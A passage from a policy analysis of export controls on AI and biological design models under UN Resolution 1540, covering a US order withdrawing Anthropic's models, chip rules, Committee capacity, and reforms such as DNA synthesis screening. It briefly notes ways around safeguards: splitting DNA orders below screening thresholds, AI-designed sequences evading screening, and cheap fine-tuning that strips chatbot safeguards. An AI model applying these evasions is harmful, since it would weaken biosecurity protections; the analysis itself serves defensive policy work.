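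The critics also objected to the method. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary pre-release tests and disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Kessler told Congress that developers who did not follow the voluntary path now knew that the Bureau had "tools at our disposal", which makes the path sound less voluntary. Just Security reports speculation that the administration singled out Anthropic because the two were already in a bitter dispute over military use of its models.

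The security concern was reasonable, but the legal basis for such a broad order was weak. A letter about a specific transfer of biological model weights to a suspected weapons programme would avoid most of these objections, because it would name the item, the recipient and the feared use, and because a file would leave the country.

### No ruling from a court, and no new law from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore did not decide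 whether a model is technology or whether remote access is an export, and the government could make the same claims in another letter.

Congress could settle the question about access by passing the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise the Bureau to regulate remote use of controlled items. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had urged Congress to pass the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the Bureau already had this power. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

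The Bureau acted without the bill, but only on chips. Its rule of November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Officials can also trigger the requirement by informing a company of the risk, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule avoids part of the legal problem by controlling the chips, which do cross borders. If a foreign data centre later starts serving a restricted customer, the Bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of this approach.

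The rule does not require a licence for finished AI models. According to Holland & Knight, however, its licence requirement also applies if the exporter has reason to know that an unrestricted customer of the data centre trains models for a restricted company or provides them to one. The rule would not stop a restricted company from training most biological design tools, because the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Training RoseTTAFold took only eight older Nvidia chips. Even a genome model as large as Evo 2 could be trained below the limit, because 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed could complete the same amount of training in about three months.

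### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

No other government appears to have used export-control law to withdraw a commercial AI model from foreigners. China comes closest in its legal powers. Since 2020 it has required companies to get a licence to export some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation algorithms. Its catalogue of restricted technologies describes kinds of technology and does not set a threshold for model weights.

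In practice China has allowed its companies to publish very capable models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and scheduled the release of its weights for later that month. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment of its hacking skills. On a benchmark that asks models to exploit 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of what the program runs, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about twenty flaws on average. The closed models therefore still had a clear lead that an American licence could protect. But a user who loses access to one can download a weaker substitute, which the American government cannot recall by letter.

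The EU regulates powerful models mainly through its AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations normally have to assess and reduce serious risks, which may include help with biological weapons. These duties apply to models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based, but the Act does not require a licence to send a model abroad. The genome model Evo 2 falls below the threshold, and such a specialised model is probably not "general-purpose" anyway.

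The United Kingdom has no equivalent law. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, mostly by agreement with developers. British export officials would have to rely on the dual-use list or their own catch-all controls. Both the EU and the UK have been affected by American controls more than they have used their own. When Anthropic shut down its models in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

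## Do states carry out Resolution 1540?

Nearly every state has reported to the UN on how it carries out Resolution 1540, but many still have no export-control law. There is no set penalty for lacking one. UN records show whether a country controls electronic transfers, but they aren't detailed enough to show whether it would require a license to transfer an AI model's weights.

### Reports and matrices

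The 1540 Committee consists of the 15 members of the Security Council and decides by consensus. The Council called on every state to send it a first report by 28 October 2004, six months after the vote, according to the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*. The report was to cover the bans and controls in paragraphs 1 to 3 and, where appropriate, later paragraphs on subjects such as control lists and assistance. Because the Council only requested these reports, a state that never sends one breaks no binding duty, but more than 180 states have reported at least once.

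Some of these reports are old. Liberia last sent one in 2013, and UN staff discussed revising it with Liberian officials in April 2026, according to UNODA's newsletter on the resolution, *1540er Issue #4* (2026). A report from 2013 cannot show how a country treats the protein-design models discussed here, because they did not yet exist.

A small Group of Experts uses the reports to fill in a matrix, a long table of the measures each country has taken. The experts add other official information, including what governments have given to international organisations. The International Peace Institute (2012), a research organisation in New York, says the Committee posts a matrix online only if the state consents, and the state can then correct it or add to it.

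The matrices the Committee published in its first decade have a row for each kind of measure and separate columns for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For each measure, the experts record the national law and the penalties that enforce it. The rows on export controls cover control lists, the inclusion of technologies, catch-all clauses, deemed exports and intangible transfers. Software has no row of its own, so an expert would probably record a software control under technologies or control lists.

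A "yes" in the row for intangible transfers means that the law covers at least some emails and downloads. The row does not show which files need a licence. The United States could have had the same "yes" before it added the weights of large closed models to its control list in January 2025, while that entry was in force, and after it deleted the entry.

The 1540 Committee's matrices are meant to help it arrange assistance and talk to governments. The Committee states on the matrix form that they are "not a tool for measuring compliance". *A Reviewed W3H Methodology* (2026), by the Chaudfontaine Group, a think tank of academics, companies and public authorities, also finds the matrices useful for arranging assistance and for identifying the main parts of a trade-control system. The group still wrote its own method for drafting and reviewing such systems. This method grew out of EU projects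 that help countries implement the resolution.

### What happens to a state that does nothing

Suppose a company in country B sells the synthesiser software that the Australia Group lists. Country B is outside the group and has no export-control law. Paragraph 3 still obliges country B to control the software, because a supplier arrangement covers it. The company emails the program to a customer abroad without a licence.

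The experts may notice that B's matrix has no entry for intangible transfers, and they can raise this with B's diplomats. B can answer that it is drafting a law, ask for help, or not reply. The matrix shows that a law is missing, but it has no record of the company's email because nobody has reported it to the UN.

| Part of the system | What the state is asked to do | If the state does nothing |
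|---|---|---|
| National report | Send one and update it (a request) | The experts use other official information |
| Matrix | Check it and agree to publication (voluntary) | The matrix may stay unpublished or out of date |
| Point of contact | Name an official the Committee can write to (a request) | The Committee has to go through the country's diplomats |
| Assistance | Ask for help with laws or training (voluntary) | Nobody imposes it |
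| National laws and controls | Adopt and enforce them (binding) | The resolution sets no penalty, though the Council could take a further decision |

The Council could impose sanctions on B under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but that would need nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Council seems very unlikely to do so over a missing licence requirement for laboratory software. B's neighbours and trading partners are more likely to put pressure on it, for example by refusing to sell it sensitive equipment until it can control re-exports.

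It would also be difficult to say exactly what B should have done. Each state decides on its own export control system and no single model exists, according to the *Best Practice Guide on UN Security Council Resolution (UNSCR) 1540 Export Controls* from the OSCE, a security organisation of European, Central Asian and North American states. The guide does name elements that every effective system needs, beginning with a clear legal basis. Country B lacks even that, so it is plainly in breach. A state with a law that covers shipments but not emails has a better defence, because the resolution largely leaves each state to judge what counts as "appropriate effective" controls.

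Most of the Committee's practical work is arranging assistance. A government describes what it needs, and the Committee publishes the request and looks for a state or organisation willing to help. The 1540 Committee's log of website updates, *What's New?* (2025), records requests from Madagascar, Benin and Guatemala in 2025. States also review each other's systems, as Singapore and the Philippines did for export controls.

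Even a small country needs a lot of coordination to carry out the resolution. Costa Rica, for example, held workshops in August 2025 and April 2026 to write a national action plan for it. According to UNODA, more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions attended the second workshop, which Germany funded. A ministry that can barely staff such a process is unlikely to have anyone who can judge whether a protein model counts as "technology".

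### How many states have the laws

By March 2026, 157 of the UN's 193 member states had named a point of contact for the resolution, according to UNODA. Naming an official is easy, however, and is weak evidence that a country has the laws the resolution requires.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) provides a better indicator. Six of its eleven members have export-control legislation, 22 years after the Council made controls compulsory. The region has large ports and electronics industries, and its governments have discussed the subject for years. The six laws differ, and the figure does not show how many cover biological software or electronic transfers. ASEAN's leaders are preparing a joint declaration on trade controls, which may persuade some of the other five members to legislate.

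The Council has identified biology and exports as weak points. In Resolution 2325, adopted after the 2016 comprehensive review, it asked for more attention to enforcement, to measures on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and to national export and trans-shipment controls. This list covers most of what paragraphs 2 and 3 of Resolution 1540 require, which suggests that much was still missing twelve years on.

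A state can also have a law without applying it. At a public–private forum in Manila in March 2026, officials repeatedly said that licensing procedures and control lists are no longer enough to judge an export control system. They wanted to know how early authorities identify risks and whether institutions follow their own compliance procedures. This matters especially for intangible transfers. Customs officers can inspect a shipment even if the exporter doesn't know about export controls, but an email is normally licensed only if the sender knows to apply.

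Many researchers don't know what the resolution requires. In May 2026 Germany's export-control office and UNODA held the first conference in southeastern Europe to explain it to universities. The host country was Albania, which had promised the year before to follow the Australia Group's guidelines. According to UNODA's summary of her speech there, Albania's deputy defence minister, Blerina Abrazhda, acknowledged that export controls were still "insufficiently understood" in the subregion.

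### The United States and Kenya

The United States has one of the most detailed systems for controlling electronic transfers. In the Federal Register (2016), the Commerce Department clarified how its export regulations apply to technology and software sent or stored electronically. Sending a controlled file out of the country is an export, just as shipping a machine is.

The 2016 rule also addressed cloud storage. Keeping an unclassified controlled file on a foreign server does not count as an export if the file stays encrypted all the way from sender to recipient, the encryption meets a set standard, and the company does not deliberately store the file in Russia or certain other countries. But anyone who knowingly releases the file by handing over the password or decryption key needs the same authorisation as they would to send the file itself.

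These provisions suit model weights rather well, though they help only if the weights are controlled. If the vaccine company with the private Ebola model were American and its weights were controlled, it could back them up in encrypted form on a server in Ireland without a licence. It would need a licence before giving the key to a partner in a country to which the control applied. Because the rule depends on who can read the file rather than where it is stored, it avoids much of the trouble with downloads that pass through several countries.

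Kenya has been working on a more basic law. It already licenses nuclear and radioactive material under a 2019 act, and it sent officials to a course on trade controls that India and UNODA ran in February 2026. Mzalendo, a group that monitors the Kenyan parliament, has published a dedicated bill from the same year. *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* (2026) lists provisions on general licences, appeals, inspectors, offences and voluntary disclosure by companies that find they have broken the rules.

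Many of the enforcement sections deal with physical goods. They cover searches of vehicles and other conveyances, entry to premises, the disposal of seized items and the cost of storing them. These powers don't stop someone who emails a file, because seizing the sender's laptop doesn't remove the recipient's copy. The sections on compliance and voluntary disclosure are more useful for software, if the bill's definition of strategic goods includes it. An inspector could then ask a company to show who received a program and whether anyone checked the customer.

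An American company generally needs a licence to email the synthesiser software to a customer outside the Australia Group. Under Resolution 1540, Kenya is supposed to have a control on such exports too. Without a dedicated law, a Kenyan official who wanted to stop a local company from emailing the same software to such a customer would probably have to find a power in statutes written for customs or nuclear safety. Passing the bill would be a large step towards compliance, even if Kenya never licenses an AI model.

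### A committee short of people

The Committee that is supposed to help countries like Kenya has had trouble running itself. It began 2025 without a chair, and the Council's monthly presidents signed its letters from January to March. The election of Panama's ambassador, Eloy Alfaro de Alba, as chair was announced only on 2 June. The Committee's members never agreed on a programme of work for that year, despite six revisions of the draft.

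In August 2025 speakers at a Council meeting called for an end to the "political deadlock" hampering the Committee, according to the United Nations press release *Security Council Split Over Export Controls, Peaceful Use of Nuclear Technology* (2025). As its title indicates, the disagreement was partly about export controls themselves, which some governments consider the core of the resolution and others see as a way for rich countries to withhold peaceful technology.

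The Committee agreed on its 2026 programme more easily. Laura Navalta, who handles the Committee's work at the British mission to the UN, told UNODA that members adopted the first draft with only minor changes. British diplomats had balanced the members' priorities while "deliberately avoiding areas that could have led to disagreement". The agreement got the Committee back to work. The British approach also suggests that the programme was unlikely to include new controls on software, which would raise the old argument about access to technology.

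The Council had again not appointed the year's chairs by its annual meeting on the Committee on 16 March 2026, so the United States, that month's president, gave the briefing. The Group of Experts had six members and three vacant posts. Council members have also disagreed over the experts' attendance at outreach events, which are one of the few chances to speak directly to the officials who draft national laws. The Committee still took part in 26 such events between August 2025 and the March meeting.

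Six people cannot closely follow the export law of 193 countries, let alone the technical debate about AI models. The group's new coordinator, Luiz Carlos de Faria of Brazil, knows the field well, having worked in his country's naval nuclear programme, for the IAEA and the OPCW, and on Nuclear Suppliers Group matters. But he and his colleagues also have to update the matrices, process requests for help and prepare a major review, and UN staff cuts have slowed translation.

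The Committee finished its first voluntary technical reference guide, on national export controls, announced its adoption on 8 September 2025, and turned to promoting it in 2026. The guide could help a country writing its first export control law, because officials could follow the steps in one document instead of comparing dozens of foreign statutes. Since the guide is voluntary, even detailed advice to require licences for downloads would not oblige country B to require them, though B would find it harder to claim that it lacked guidance.

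### Preparing for the 2027 review

Resolution 2663 requires the Committee to complete a comprehensive review of Resolution 1540's implementation before December 2027. In December 2025, the Committee published a paper on how it would conduct the review. It then began updating the matrices and invited states to send new information by the end of May 2026. The United Kingdom plans to revise its matrix completely, with several departments contributing.

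The updated matrices will be the review's main evidence, so its findings will depend on what the experts record in them. If they record only whether a country controls intangible transfers, the review won't be able to count the countries that would require an export license for a biological design tool. A government could fill part of this gap, without anyone else's consent, by explaining in its report how it classifies model weights.

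In UNODA's account of the March meeting, Council members spoke about new technology only in general terms. All of them stressed the resolution's relevance as technology changes rapidly and routes to proliferation evolve. Several focused on more familiar difficulties, such as the shortage of technical help for developing countries.

Discussion outside the Council chamber is more specific. Participants in the Manila forum named AI and biotechnology among the technologies that challenge export controls, and noted that these cross borders in both tangible and intangible form. On 29 June, researchers at a University of Warwick symposium discussed how AI, intangible transfers and services sold over the internet affect the resolution's implementation. UNODA took part by video link. In May, UNODA launched an updated version of its online course on the resolution, which gives more space to science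 and technology. The course has had nearly 2,000 users since 2019, many of them officials.

In November 2025 UNODA proposed an AI tool to help national authorities identify controlled items and spot signs of proliferation, and asked donors to fund it. An official in a small licensing office might find it very useful for deciding whether a pump or a fermenter is on a control list. But it could not settle whether a protein model needs a licence, because the answer is not in the lists.

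The programme for the rest of 2026 included an August workshop on biosecurity and trade controls with the African Union in Addis Ababa, and an open briefing for all UN members in October. The Committee had moved the briefing from March so that disarmament diplomats already in New York for the General Assembly could attend.

### Did the Council have the right to make this law?

Some of the reluctance to carry out the resolution comes from how the Council adopted it. States normally accept international obligations by joining a treaty, and they can stay out if they dislike the terms. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the NPT, but Resolution 1540 still requires them to pass laws on nuclear weapons and materials. It binds every other UN member too, although only the Council's 15 members could vote on it in 2004.

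Defenders of the resolution reply that these states did consent when they joined the UN, because Article 25 of the Charter commits members to carry out the Council's decisions. Critics answer that members agreed to obey decisions about particular crises, and that nobody in 1945 expected the Council to write permanent general law. Most of the Council's binding decisions do have a narrower target. The WTO's *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls* separates resolutions of general application, such as 1540, from those that concern specific countries.

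The Charter's wording favours the defenders. Article 39 lets the Council act on "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to come from a named state. Article 41 lists measures short of force that the Council may order, such as cutting trade. Laws against non-State actors are not on the list, but in 1995 the appeals chamber of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal held that the listed measures are only examples. That ruling makes it difficult to argue that the Council may use only the measures Article 41 names, but it concerned the Council's power to create a court and does not settle how far the Council may legislate.

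A more political objection is that five governments with nuclear weapons drafted a resolution to keep such weapons from others, and that any of them can veto a change to it. Supporters point out that Pakistan, which had sharply criticised the draft, was on the Council and voted for it, and that states outside the Council spoke in the open debate. The Council has also renewed the Committee's mandate unanimously several times, with different elected members. These replies are reasonable, but states outside the Council had no vote on the resolution, and each of the five can still veto changes to it.

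Supporters can also point out that governments have since sent reports to the Committee, named contacts and asked for help with their laws, which they would hardly have done if they considered the resolution invalid. This is probably the best answer to the claim that the resolution lacks authority. It is weaker evidence that states would accept an extension, because a government that reported on how it guards anthrax has not agreed to license computer files.

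Poorer countries also complain that the Council imposed work on them without providing the money. The resolution partly addresses this by requiring only "appropriate" controls and by inviting states that can help others to do so. Small island states, for example, may have few officials and no industry that makes listed goods, and UNODA has proposed a training project for them. But several Council members conceded in March 2026 that access to assistance was still limited.

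States can choose which controls are appropriate, which makes the resolution easier to accept but also lets country B do very little about software. If the Council prescribed exactly which models to license and how, states could no longer adapt the duty to their circumstances, and the objections of 2004 would be stronger. The resolution has no penalty for noncompliance, so a government that thought the Council had gone too far could leave the new rule out of its law.

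## What repairs have been proposed, and what stands in their way?

Resolution 1540 does not clearly oblige a government to object when a university publishes a design tool that helps with toxins. Some reformers want to reinterpret the resolution, amend it, or add high-risk models to a control list. Others want to control who can use the models, what DNA those users can order, or who can get the chips that train the largest models. Screening DNA orders has broad support and has advanced furthest in law. None of these proposals would recall an open-weight model that people have already copied.

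### Guidance on "related materials"

The 1540 Committee could publish a short note explaining that "materials, equipment and technology" in the resolution's footnote includes software and model weights. This would not require a new resolution. The Committee could attach the note to its voluntary guide on export controls and add a row for software to its matrices. SIPRI has asked governments for similar guidance on when a trained model counts as controlled technology under their own laws.

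The note would help most with the synthesiser software that the Australia Group lists, because a government outside the group could no longer easily argue that the resolution covers machines and drawings but not programs. It would help in the same way with model weights if a supplier group or the country's own control list covered them.

Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, rejects this reading. She argues that "related materials" has always meant things like precursors, toxins and specialised equipment, that states have never treated AI systems as part of it, and that only a substantial legal amendment could include them. But the footnote also refers to items covered by the supplier groups and national lists, which have included software since at least 2021. The United States listed the weights of the largest closed models for almost two years but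 never enforced that entry, so it is weak evidence of state practice. Nicolini is right about the outcome for most models, because a note from the Committee would not turn an unlisted model into "related materials".

The Committee decides by consensus, so any of its 15 members could block the note, and some governments already see export controls as a way to withhold technology. A government that prefers the broader reading could adopt it alone and say so in its report for the 2027 review. If several dozen did this, they would create the state practice that Nicolini finds missing.

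### Changing the resolution, or adopting another

Nicolini proposes two ways for the Security Council to change the law. It could amend Resolution 1540 to include AI, autonomous systems and machine-learning algorithms in its definitions, and to require states to pass laws on AI-enabled weapons and report on private AI development that affects national security. Or it could adopt a separate resolution on emerging technologies, which would regulate dual-use software, require states to control access to cloud computing for AI training, and create international oversight of AI companies. She thinks an amendment would avoid the politics of drafting a new resolution but might extend Resolution 1540 too far, while a separate resolution would fit the technology better but could take years to negotiate.

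Amending Resolution 1540 and adopting a separate resolution would face similar obstacles, because the Council can amend a resolution only by adopting another one. Either way, the text needs nine votes and no veto, and members would argue over the same definitions. A separate resolution does have one practical advantage, because reopening the 2004 footnotes would let governments that dislike the existing duties bargain over those duties too.

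Nicolini's study also deliberately leaves out AI that helps people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Her main example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that circles an area before diving at a target. UN experts reported in 2021 that it may have chosen and attacked targets in Libya in 2020 without a human decision, though she acknowledges that this finding is contested. A militia with such drones is a serious danger, but Resolution 1540 does not cover the drones because their explosives are conventional. New rules designed for them could work well and still leave country B's university free to publish its model.

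A narrower amendment would fit biological tools better. The Council could take the wording on intangible transfers and weapons-related information from the preambles of later resolutions and put it in a binding paragraph. This would supply the wording that Punzi's proposal lacks and cover unlisted models in every country, but it would also cover many microbiology textbooks. Exempting public information would fix that but would also exempt open-weight models. The drafters could instead limit the duty to information that a government knows to be seriously dangerous, but each government would then judge for itself whether it had that knowledge.

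Leading AI developers briefed the Council on 23 September 2026, giving it a chance to discuss the subject. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an international ban on developing biological weapons with AI, for countries to test models by the same standards, and for a way to report serious incidents. The ban would add little, because the BWC and the laws that Resolution 1540 requires already cover such work, whatever tools people use. Common testing standards would be more useful, because an export-control entry based on a model's capabilities would need them.

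Neither that report nor Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, published before Council members spoke, mentions a proposal on non-State actors or on Resolution 1540. A delegate may have made one that the reporters left out. The concern about non-State actors goes back at least to the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, when British Foreign Secretary James Cleverly warned that the technology could help both states and non-State actors seeking weapons, as ThePrint reported.

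The United States, which can veto any resolution, told the September meeting that it opposed a global regulatory body. The day before, President Trump had said he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. A supporter of a new resolution could answer that Resolution 1540 created no such body and left each government to write its own laws. That argument might reassure Washington about a narrow text on biological weapons, but it would be unlikely to do so if the text set up international oversight of American AI companies.

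### A new entry on the Australia Group's list

If the Australia Group listed high-risk biological models, Resolution 1540 would extend the duty to control them to every UN member without needing an amendment. The idea has support, but mostly in general terms. Nicolini includes export controls for "high-risk AI models" in a list of measures to agree on with companies, but doesn't say which regime should write them. Khlaaf and her co-authors want export controls to focus on training data. The most workable Australia Group entry would probably cover models trained on unpublished experiments with a listed pathogen to predict or design changes to it.

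The Australia Group's members would have to adopt this entry by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of security agreements, shows how consensus can fail. Other countries have accused Russia, a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, of blocking updates to that arrangement's control lists. Russia does not belong to the Australia Group, so it could not block this entry, but any participant could. In 2021, the group took only about three months to move from discussing synthesiser software to adopting an entry for it.

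Members could also list the training data itself. Officials would not have to test what a table of mutation effects can do, and the control would apply before anybody trained a model. But a badly written entry could slow outbreak research. Users of the virus database GISAID must register and agree not to pass the data on, so some of that data may fall outside the public-domain exclusion. A laboratory tracking bird flu might then need a licence to send sequences to a colleague abroad. Limiting the entry to unpublished measurements of how mutations change a pathogen would avoid most of these delays.

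Members could remove the public-domain exclusion for biological models so that developers could not avoid the controls by publishing, but they would then require licences to export files that anyone can download. The loophole matters more for universities, which usually want to publish, than for companies, which usually want to keep valuable data secret.

### Who would lose access, and where they might go

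Many governments have complained since 2004 that their scientists need foreign technology for medicine and agriculture, but that exporting countries decide who may have it. Any new export control would revive this complaint. China and India have both made it in recent years, and the cooperation clauses of the NPT and the weapons conventions give it a legal basis. It also has a practical basis, because a vaccine laboratory that waits six months for a licence during an epidemic loses time it can't recover.

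Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes the case for open models from a developing country's perspective. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI needs. Open weights let people elsewhere use and adapt models they could not have trained. This argument applies somewhat differently to biological tools, many of which need few chips. A small laboratory might be able to afford the computing but would still lack the specialists and experimental data that went into the model.

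Gomes also argues that restricting open models can move the risk elsewhere, because some people who lose easy, legal access to a model will turn to informal copies or to foreign providers with fewer rules, where nobody can monitor them. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had banned. Gomes also gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a capable open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite American restrictions on chips.

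These examples show that people get round a ban when a substitute is easy to find, but not that restrictions increase the total danger, and none of them involves a biological design tool. The argument is persuasive for general protein models, because many similar ones are already public and a licence requirement would mostly lead users to download a different one. It is much weaker for the vaccine company's Ebola model, since nobody else has the measurements that make it useful.

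Wasil and colleagues suggest a partial answer to the objection about access. The IAEA and the OPCW give their members practical help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry, partly to give countries a reason to join. Governments that restricted biological models could likewise promise public-health laboratories quick licensing decisions or supervised use of the models. Such promises would not satisfy a country that wants its own copy of the weights.

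### Vetting users

Under managed access, a developer or hosting company keeps the weights on its own servers and checks people before letting them use the riskiest tools. Large AI companies already vet some users this way, and the OPCW's advisers have discussed doing the same for chemistry software. A developer can start without anyone's agreement, and a government could make vetting compulsory or a condition of research grants.

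The vaccine company could use this arrangement with its partner abroad instead of emailing the weights. It would confirm that the partner's laboratory exists, ask about the project and open an account. The partner would submit virus variants and receive predictions. If the partner made requests unrelated to vaccines, the company could investigate or close the account. A prediction might still contain controlled technology and need an export licence, but the partner would never hold weights that it could copy.

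Small university laboratories cannot easily run such a service, and their staff would struggle to judge whether an unfamiliar institute in another country is genuine. A shared host could make these checks for many developers. It would also have the identity records that Anthropic lacked in June 2026, so it could obey a government order without cutting everyone off.

Scientists have good reason to object to managed access, because they often need the weights to reproduce a result or retrain a model for a new problem, and an account that returns only predictions does not let them do either. The host could offer retraining as a service, but that also carries risks. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of both open and closed chatbots by fine-tuning them, which cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's paid service. Keeping weights on a server therefore protects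 a model only if the host also controls how customers may change it.

Managed access best suits models that depend on private data, which are also the easiest to cover with a control-list entry. For other models, Gomes thinks subsidised, monitored cloud services could keep more users where auditors can see them, although people determined to evade monitoring would still leave. Gomes would rather keep weights open and build safeguards into the chips that run them. This looks less promising for biology, since small models already run on ordinary machines without such safeguards.

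### Screening DNA orders

Someone who designs a harmful protein or virus on a computer still has to make it, which usually means buying synthetic DNA. Many suppliers compare each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer and the purpose before deciding whether to fill the order. They do not need to know whether the customer used an open-weight model, a private one or no model at all, so screening does not require anyone to define a dangerous model.

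Screening also fits Resolution 1540 better than controls on model weights do. The Australia Group lists DNA that codes for certain toxins and for parts of dangerous pathogens, so this DNA already counts as "related materials" under the resolution. A government could present compulsory screening as one of the "appropriate effective" measures it must take to secure such materials, although the resolution does not mention screening.

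DNA synthesis screening began as a voluntary practice. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and in the mid-2000s private organisations developed software that gene-synthesis companies could use to check orders (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). In April 2024 the US government told researchers with federal life-science grants to buy only from suppliers that followed its screening framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework.

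The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026. It takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington. Federally funded life scientists must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers have several duties:

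- They must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- The benchtop machines they sell must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

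A researcher who violates the policy can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against their whole institution. These penalties are much stronger incentives than the 2024 framework offered, but the policy does not cover private laboratories that take no federal money, or suppliers that sell only to them.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, relays further criticisms from American scientists who broadly welcome the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. A protein of 300 amino acids needs 900 letters of DNA, or at least 19 such pieces, and usually more because neighbouring pieces have to overlap. Joining them takes skill, so the 50-letter threshold would still hinder a beginner. Gigi Gronvall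 of Johns Hopkins University notes that laboratories can alter DNA without ordering it, and that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money for its new work.

AI-designed sequences are another problem because a new protein may do the same harm as a known toxin without closely resembling it. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, warns of this in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and adds that AI could help a customer split a dangerous design into parts that look harmless separately. His company would benefit from rules binding its cheaper competitors, but his warning is consistent with the Microsoft research on AI-generated sequences that got past screening. Regularly testing screening systems against such sequences would help, and NTI wants Congress to authorise it.

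Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private customers. The Republican Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill, S. 3741, in January 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to make gene-synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would cover every such company that sells to American customers and provide for audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI wants the sponsors to merge it with the House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with American DNA manufacturers, called for compulsory screening in an open letter that FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis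 Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced in June. Their support doesn't make screening a bad safeguard, but the AI companies have an obvious interest in one that falls mostly on another industry.

The British government issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would require suppliers to screen, but only once the European Parliament and the member states had adopted it. Foreign suppliers may adopt American rules before their own governments write any. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that companies abroad will screen to keep selling to the United States. This is plausible for large exporters, but a company with only local customers has no such incentive to pay for screening.

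Screening would also do nothing about a poison that a chemist makes without DNA. Addressing the risk from the molecule generators that worried the OPCW's advisers would require separate controls on chemical ingredients and on laboratories that make compounds to order.

### A treaty modelled on the NPT

Proposals for an "NPT for AI" mostly concern the advanced chips that developers use to train the largest models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a Secure Chips Agreement backed by a new international AI agency. Only countries that regulated large training runs to the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Chipmakers and major buyers would first record who owned each chip. Later, inspectors would audit the records, and chips might confirm their location or stop working if their use was not authorized.

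Belfield prefers controlling chips because few companies make them. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain depend on a single company. A small group of countries could therefore run the agreement, which makes it more practical than a worldwide ban on copying files.

The agreement might reduce the risk from very large chatbots, but it would not cover most biological design tools. Belfield deliberately excludes small-scale computing and focuses on models trained with about 10^26 operations or more, and even Evo 2 falls far below that. A country could follow every rule while a laboratory there trained a toxin-design model on equipment the laboratory already owned.

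Belfield anticipates several objections, including that the agreement would encourage smuggling, antagonise China and, as the NPT did, divide the world into permitted and excluded countries. He answers that American chip controls already create these problems, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. In 2024 he also considered smuggling fairly insignificant. That view is harder to maintain after a case Gomes describes, in which American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about seven months.

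A treaty on model weights would cover biological tools directly but would be very hard to verify. Wasil and colleagues contrast the IAEA and the OPCW, which send inspectors, with the BWC, under which the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme went undetected until defectors exposed it. Inspectors could not count every copy of a model, and companies would resist showing them private models. The United States rejected inspections under the BWC partly to protect commercial secrets. A treaty would also bind only the countries that ratified it, unlike a Council resolution.

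| Proposal | Gap it would close | Gap it would leave | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
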